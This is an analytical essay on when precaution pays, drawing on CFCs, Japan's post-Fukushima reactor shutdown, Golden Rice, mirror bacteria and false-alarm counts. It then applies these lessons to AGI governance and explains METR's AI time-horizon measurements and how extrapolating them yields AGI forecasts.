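When the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans in 1978, the prediction that they would deplete the ozone layer came from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss. The ban cost little, because manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps and roll-on sticks, and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays. But it did not cover refrigerators, foams or industrial solvents, and most other countries did much less. World use of CFCs dipped and then began to rise again.

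Meanwhile, estimates of the danger kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost. Its estimate rose to more than 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A government that followed the latest estimate would have been least concerned in 1984, a year before British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds.

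Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, after which members could tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 they had used this power to commit the richer countries to stopping nearly all production by 1996. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought early regulation, but it expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. It accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

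Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials at roughly twice the cost of the protocol, not counting the skin cancers it prevented. Some of the replacement gases, however, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those as well.

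### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan shut down its nuclear power stations after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The meltdowns had shown that the danger was real, but people did not know how likely another accident was, or how much harm low doses of radiation do. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Two at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015.

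Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported coal, gas and oil, and passed the cost on to customers. Prices had been similar across Japan before the accident. Afterwards they rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, but by only about 15 per cent in regions that had used little nuclear power. The researchers could therefore compare regions that had the same weather shocks and national policies but different price rises.

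The researchers studied 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10 per cent rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent, with a clearer effect in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating. Deaths rise in freezing weather, mainly from heart and circulatory disease, and they rose more when electricity was expensive. Of the 1,683 deaths a year from temperatures below freezing in these cities, the researchers attribute 320 to the price rises, or 1,280 over four years. The cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

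Radiation is projected to cause about 130 deaths eventually. Another 1,232 people had died by March 2015 as a result of the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. On these figures, the accident's total is about 1,360 deaths. The direct estimate of deaths from the shutdown, which covers the 21 cities, is slightly lower than that total. Scaling the estimate up to include people elsewhere gives about three times the accident's total, but this assumes that they faced similar temperatures and cut back on heating in the same way.

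The deaths caused by the shutdown should be compared with those that accidents at the other reactors might have caused, not with the toll of the original accident, which no shutdown could undo. If another accident would have killed 1,360 people, Japan would have needed to expect more than three of them in four years to justify 4,500 deaths. If it might have killed 100,000, a 4.5 per cent chance over the four years would have been enough. These figures leave out the land an accident contaminates and the people who lose their homes. They also leave out the shutdown's other effects, which include deaths from the extra air pollution, and the fuel and other costs of replacing nuclear power, which the Japanese government put at 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of national income.

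*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an early version of the study, concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident had. The later version keeps the comparison but makes the more modest claim that governments should take such harms into account, which seems hard to dispute. Governments can also take a precaution and reduce its side effects, for example by paying the winter heating bills of poor and elderly people.

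### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype of Golden Rice, genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The developers offered it free for humanitarian use. Groups such as Greenpeace opposed it, arguing that cheaper remedies existed and that the project was a way to win acceptance for other modified crops. By 2012 no country had approved it.

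Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated the harm from a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice in India. They used the pessimistic scenario from earlier research on the country's vitamin A deficiency, in which the rice does relatively little good. Even so, they found that at least 1.4 million years of healthy life had been lost because of the delay, or about 2 million without discounting later years.

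They also asked how much harm a government would have to fear for waiting to make sense. Waiting has an option value, meaning that it is worth something to keep a choice open until more is known. In their model, immediate approval brings a net benefit N but also a feared, irreversible harm. A government that waits avoids the harm if it is real, but loses the benefits in the meantime. It should approve the rice at once if it values the harm at less than

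N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

where μ is the discount rate, q is the probability that the fear proves unfounded, and h is the chance per year that the question is settled. Wesseler and Zilberman valued a year of healthy life at only $500, which made N about $2.76 billion. With a discount rate of about 3 per cent, an even chance that the fear was unfounded and an expected wait of ten years, the threshold is 61 per cent of N, or $1.7 billion. Introducing the rice would have cost about $20 million. They cite reviews that found no evidence that modified crops harm human health, and they attribute the hesitation to political opposition.

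The most disputed assumption is that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. The original prototype contained little beta-carotene, and critics say the breeding took much longer than its promoters had expected. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had thought 2002 realistic, and that regulation slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, developers had to settle on one and cross it into local varieties, when they might otherwise have modified many varieties at once. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from precaution and how much from the ordinary difficulty of making a new crop. On the study's averages, each year of delay due to breeding alone lowers the estimate of life years lost to precaution by about 200,000, undiscounted.

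The other main objection is that vitamin supplements and better diets can also prevent vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone. They answer that deficiency has fallen in places such as the Philippines but remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

The Philippines was the first country to allow commercial growing of Golden Rice, in July 2021. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that held it. Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the court acted because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the effects of the rice and of a modified eggplant. The court went further than the Rio Declaration, which uses the same phrase but says only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying measures to prevent environmental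 damage. By treating uncertainty as a reason to stop a product, the court put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement does. Greenpeace welcomed the court's later decision to uphold the ban until there is "proof of safety", a standard that would be hard for any food to meet.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). Philippine regulators still approve some modified crops. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that they cleared another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. ISAAA promotes such crops and has been running workshops for the country's judges.

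### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, although chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. The body breaks these down slowly, so they might make good drugs.

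In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life", along with a technical report of about 300 pages. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that keep bacteria in check recognise their hosts the same way, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, and might spread through people, animals and crops with few natural enemies. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making mirror cells and stopped.

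They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extremely dangerous. This is strong precaution that reverses the burden of proof, but few of the usual objections apply. The promising drugs need only mirror molecules, which the scientists did not propose giving up, so a ban on mirror organisms satisfies Gardiner's condition that the gains forgone be small. It also seems to pass Steel's consistency test, since it is hard to think of a catastrophe that not making mirror bacteria would cause.

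It is difficult to decide where to stop. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed which steps toward a mirror cell to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, could make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. So far the restraint is voluntary. In its January 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats to humanity and noted that the international community had no plan to address it.

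It is too early to say what the warning about mirror bacteria achieved, and if it succeeds, people may never find out. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but they would need a living mirror bacterium to settle whether it is dangerous. A society that avoids such a catastrophe therefore gets no proof that the danger was real, and sceptics can call the precaution a false alarm.

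### How common are false alarms?

Five well-known cases cannot show how often precaution is wasted. Hansen and Tickner tried to count such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published as a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and drew up a list of 88 cases in which somebody had alleged a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. A case counted as a real false alarm only if it passed two tests. Regulators had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", defined as at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Their list sorts as follows:

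| Judgement | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss, acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, Southern corn leaf blight |

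Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because more than a third of the cases were unsettled and some of those may turn out to be false alarms. If we count only the cases where the risk was either real or a confirmed false alarm, the share rises to 4 in 32, or one in eight. The share also depends on what counts as an alarm. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine acted on a danger that did not exist, but the case isn't counted because no regulator acted on it too. If all eleven unregulated alarms were groundless, which is probably too generous to the critics, the share would be 15 in 43, or about a third.

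Hansen and Tickner also required more evidence to call an alarm false than to call a risk real. They wanted high confidence that the suspected harm was absent before calling an alarm false, but they counted acid rain as a real risk because pollution had damaged some highly sensitive forests, even though most forests seemed unharmed. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

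The choice of cases is a deeper problem. A list of precautions that critics objected to is not a sample of all precautions. It omits the ones nobody complained about, whether they worked or not, and the recombinant DNA guidelines, which may be the best-known unnecessary precaution of the period. Critics presumably offered the examples they thought strongest, so it counts against them that 28 of the dangers were real. This shows that critics are often wrong about false alarms, but it doesn't show how often regulators are wrong. The publishing agency also had a point of view. Its stated aim was to illustrate how damaging the neglect of precaution can be, and another chapter, which The Nature Institute quotes, argues for more precaution with modified crops.

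In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the government spent over $100 million on the campaign and probably as much again on lawsuits and compensation.

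Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew, and the programme left the country with a national system for tracking disease. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, and the few members who considered it during a break feared that distribution would take too long. Making the vaccine would have cost mostly money if the flu did not return, while injecting millions of healthy people risked harming them.

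### What carries over to AGI

Precaution has been easiest where few people had to cooperate. Berg's pause depended on a limited number of laboratories, many with the same funder, and a small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. AGI is similar for now, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But a thief could copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a chemical factory, and more organisations will be able to train their own as computing gets cheaper. An agreement among today's leading developers could therefore work at first and then fail as others catch up.

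AGI differs most from the successful cases in the money at stake. When Berg and his colleagues called for their pause, no industry existed to object. Genentech, which did most to commercialise the technique, was not founded until 1976. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales. The companies trying to build AGI, by contrast, expect it to be the centre of their business, and governments hope it will bring military and economic advantages. Mirror life is easier to give up than AGI because hardly anyone is making money from it. If this pattern holds, the easiest time to agree on limits for a particular AI capability is before anyone has a product that depends on it.

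Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or running a film recommendation service. That makes AGI development more like the Soviet weapons programme, which outsiders failed to expose for years. Inspectors could look inside data centres or track the specialised chips used there, but they would need access that countries and companies may not want to give.

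The American spray-can ban did little harm because there was a good substitute, while the Japanese shutdown and the delay to Golden Rice did much more because the alternatives were poor. AGI has substitutes for some purposes. Hospitals can buy systems that only read scans, and drug companies can use models built specifically for proteins. Restricting general systems would do less harm where such tools work well. But a narrow tool cannot replace a machine that does most kinds of paid work, which is what AGI developers hope to sell. A restriction might also push people towards something worse, such as a less careful developer abroad, just as Japan's power companies turned to coal and oil.

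The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how long it lasts. The NIH could relax its guidelines within a few years because a standing committee reviewed them and scientists kept producing evidence. Members of the Montreal Protocol used regular reviews to tighten their rules. Golden Rice, whose permit has been in court for more than two years, is an example of what can happen without such a process.

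AGI rules could copy the committee and the reviews, but the evidence would be harder to gather. Biologists spent years studying the same laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so each experiment added to what they knew about it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a finding that one model is safe may not hold for the next. Some of the experiments may also be dangerous. A biologist could test a suspect bacterium on mice in a sealed room, but someone would have to build an AI more capable than its testers to learn how it behaves.

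## Measuring a capability trend and extending it

New AI models appear often, which helps planners because researchers can track progress by giving each one the same test. The best-known series of such measurements is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are hard to interpret. A score of 60 per cent does not show what work a model can do. Models also soon score close to 100 per cent on most benchmarks, after which further improvement barely shows in the scores. A time horizon is expressed in hours of human work, which people can understand without knowing the test.

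### How METR measures a time horizon

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of up to thirty. Each task has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result.

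METR then paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

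These people were new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes two hours for a competent person who is new to it.

Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A run counts as a success if it reaches the standard set for the human workers. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

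p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × e^(−1.39/β).

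A model with an h of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80 per cent horizon of only 24 minutes, but it should still complete about one in five ten-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

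According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50 per cent success rate reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long a model works on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

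The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time. The method uses release dates only in this step, so it does not force the growth to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, therefore accept the exponential growth as a finding, though they propose a better way of estimating the horizons.

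The endpoints give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, which is one every 6.3 months. The line fitted to all the models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 6.8 months (207 days), because o3 lies above it.

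To see how much the result depends on luck, Kwa and colleagues drew new samples of tasks and runs from their data 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. In 95 per cent of the samples, the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days. They trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks at a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times and found the same pattern. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

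### The estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR published its first estimate in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The paper estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but they had data on few recent models.

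In January 2026 they revised the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how they added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had actually been timed on only five of those. The revision produced these doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where METR gives them:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
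|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. For later models, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, from 5.4 months to 4.3, because they lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks were probably of a slightly different kind, so the two versions of the task set measure slightly different trends.

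The starting date matters even more than the tasks. On the new tasks, the doubling time is six and a half months if the trend line starts in 2019 and less than three months if it starts in 2024. The earlier start uses more models and is less affected by a chance run of strong results, but the later start is better if companies have permanently changed how they train models.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, researchers need tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the newest models were failing very few. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged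 set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next set of tasks came in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Models did worse on the update's open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

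The increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is a little over one doubling in seven to nine months, which looks more like the old seven-month trend than the new one. The comparison is too weak to show a slowdown, because the two figures come from different tasks and the first could easily have been half or double what METR reported. It is still a reason to try both doubling times when extending the trend.

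### Training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the oldest series of this kind. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over a longer period, compute has grown more slowly, roughly tripling or quadrupling each year, which means it doubled every six to eight months.

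Compute is useful for planning because it is partly visible in advance. A company has to order chips, secure electricity and put up buildings long before it trains a model with them. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, since they follow from the economics of hardware and investors' willingness to risk their own money. Compute is also measured in physical units, which avoids disputes over whether a test was too easy.

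However, the compute used to train a model doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of calculations, and a badly designed training run can waste many of them. Until 2024 compute and time horizons grew at similar rates, so a forecaster could have used either to estimate the other. But a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, much faster than compute. Part of the reason may be reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Newsroom America credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

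The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, measures results, as the time horizon does, but covers much more than software. It combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks are saturated, as long as some models are tested on both old and new ones.

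Nguyen and Fithian note that combining so many tests makes the score harder to interpret. METR ties its scale to human working time, while the Epoch index has no outside unit. A rise of ten points means that a model is better, but it does not correspond to any particular number of hours, jobs or scientific discoveries. An average can also hide a weakness, since a model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics while staying poor at some other skill that AGI would need.

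The index rose about twice as fast after early 2024 as before, which is some evidence that the speed-up in METR's series was not caused by its choice of software tasks. But the comparison assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, doubts that benchmarks can support this assumption. If benchmarks only rank models, as finishing places rank runners in a race, they can't show how many times faster progress has become.

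METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed raises the same question. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The best public figure is for Anthropic's own benchmark score, the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on this score sped up 1.9-fold and that METR considers the cause uncertain. Outsiders cannot convert that speed-up into a new doubling time for the horizon.

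Each series misses something different, so Sarma and colleagues advise planners to compare several signals rather than rely on one. Only the time horizon has a unit that planners can use directly to make a forecast in months.

### Extending the trend

If a horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, after m months it will equal the current horizon multiplied by 2^(m ÷ doubling time). Setting this equal to a target and solving for m gives the formula for extending the trend:

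months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 6.19 times the current horizon of 27 hours. Since log₂ 6.19 is 2.63, the horizon has to double 2.63 times, which takes 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table repeats the calculation for a work-year of 2,000 hours and for the older doubling time of seven months, counting from late November 2026.

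| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.63 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (mid-2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.21 | 22.4 months (autumn 2028) | 43.5 months (mid-2030) |

If growth is exponential, AI would take only about 2.4 times as long to reach work-year tasks as work-month tasks, although they are twelve times as long. Even a very demanding target may therefore be only a few years further off than a modest one.

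In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation for a work-month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide, but they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. The interval covered only noise in the data. They thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to work outside their tests.

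If the current horizon is really 13.5 hours and not 27, every date in the table becomes one doubling time later. An interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower. A mistake in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. The choice between 3.6 and seven months changes the date by nine months for a work-month and 21 months for a work-year.

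The forecast also depends on the reliability required. A company might tolerate a 50 per cent failure rate if it can check the work cheaply and try again, but not if a failure would shut down a hospital's computers. If the 80 per cent horizon is still about a fifth of the 50 per cent one, or 5.4 hours, it would reach a work-month in 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower, roughly twice as long as in the table.

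The doubling time may not stay constant. Kwa and colleagues expected that AI's growing share of AI research would speed up the trend, while limits on compute could slow it. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year in about 17 months, compared with 22 if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year in about 29 months.

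In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 36 months, and the formula predicts an infinite horizon in late 2029. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so this prediction does not prove that the model is broken. Forecasters who expect recursive self-improvement often use curves of this shape. The existing data cannot settle whether they are right, because a curve that accelerates by 10 per cent per doubling looks much like a straight line over the short period in which anyone would have noticed the change.

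The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which is not quite true. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so models passed through that range easily. A jump from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than one from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives some support to an extrapolation that starts from 27 hours. But only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so there is very little evidence about month-long tasks.

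### From a time horizon to AGI

Nobody has shown that any particular time horizon amounts to AGI, so the dates in the table are forecasts of test results, not of AGI. People often overlook this difference. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that enthusiasts have used METR's chart to claim that AGI is close, and that chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it, though the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do.

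Kwa and colleagues chose a work-month as their target partly because of an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He wrote that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee needs to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as a person does. But Ngo meant tasks of every kind, and Kwa and colleagues state that an AI with a work-month horizon on the software and research tasks they tested would not be the AI he described.

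AGI would have to do much more than software work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons for real work at those companies, at 80 per cent success, are 33 to 41 times shorter than the METR trend implies.

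The formula can convert such gaps into time. If the horizon for an important kind of work is 1/100 of the horizon for software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. If the shorter one grows more slowly, the lag in years keeps increasing.

The horizon AGI would need is just as uncertain. One could argue for a threshold of ten work-years, or 20,000 hours, because the work of a scientist or a chief executive may depend on judgements that take years to prove right or wrong. One could also argue for a threshold of a few days, because much paid work may consist of short, separate tasks. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A bookkeeper's year, for example, consists largely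 of short jobs that another bookkeeper could take over with good notes, so an AI with a horizon of a few days might be able to do nearly all of it. How much of the economy's other work can be divided this way is an open question.

Together these assumptions affect the forecast more than the uncertainty in the trend does. Two people might extend the same chart from the same 27 hours. One thinks that a work-month horizon in software is enough for AGI and uses the 3.6-month doubling time, so expects AGI in September 2027. The other requires ten work-years in fields that lag software by a factor of 100 and uses the seven-month doubling time, so expects it in 2036. Even if both used the 3.6-month doubling time, their forecasts would differ by about four years.

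## Checking whether the trend can be trusted

The simplest check on a trend is to see how well it would have predicted recent results. In early 2025, the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of 50 minutes, and METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. On that trend, the best public models of November 2026 should have had a horizon of about seven hours, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon had doubled five times in 21 months, or once every 4.2 months. A planner who relied on the long-run trend would have expected this result 14 months later.

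In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a prediction that allowed for such a speed-up. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR measured the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

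In March, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the January forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, Cotra seems to have overreacted to a single measurement with a very wide margin of error.

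### How other technology trends have held up

Seven years of data on one AI measure is a short record, but economists have tested similar forecasts on many older technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They then made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened.

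Wright's law and a generalised Moore's law did best. Both hold that cost falls by a fixed percentage, either each time total production to date doubles (Wright) or each year (Moore). Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two gave nearly the same forecasts because production tended to grow exponentially.

This matters for AI because the two rules give different predictions for what happens if investment slows. The time horizon will grow more slowly once companies stop increasing their spending so fast if progress depends on effort, as Wright's law suggests, but not if it depends only on the passage of time. As long as spending keeps growing exponentially, we can't tell from the chart which rule is right.

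Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how fast forecast errors grow. They treated progress in 53 technologies as a steady trend with random shocks, each of which shifts all later values. In its simplest form, their result is

typical error = σ × √(t + t²/m)

where t is how many years ahead the forecast looks, m is how many years of data it uses, and σ is how far a single year's progress typically departs from the average. The t under the root comes from luck in the years ahead. The t²/m comes from misjudging the slope, which does more damage the further one extends the line. The table applies the formula to a trend line that starts in 2019 and one that starts in 2024, giving errors as multiples of σ.

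| Years ahead | With 8 years of data | With 3 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
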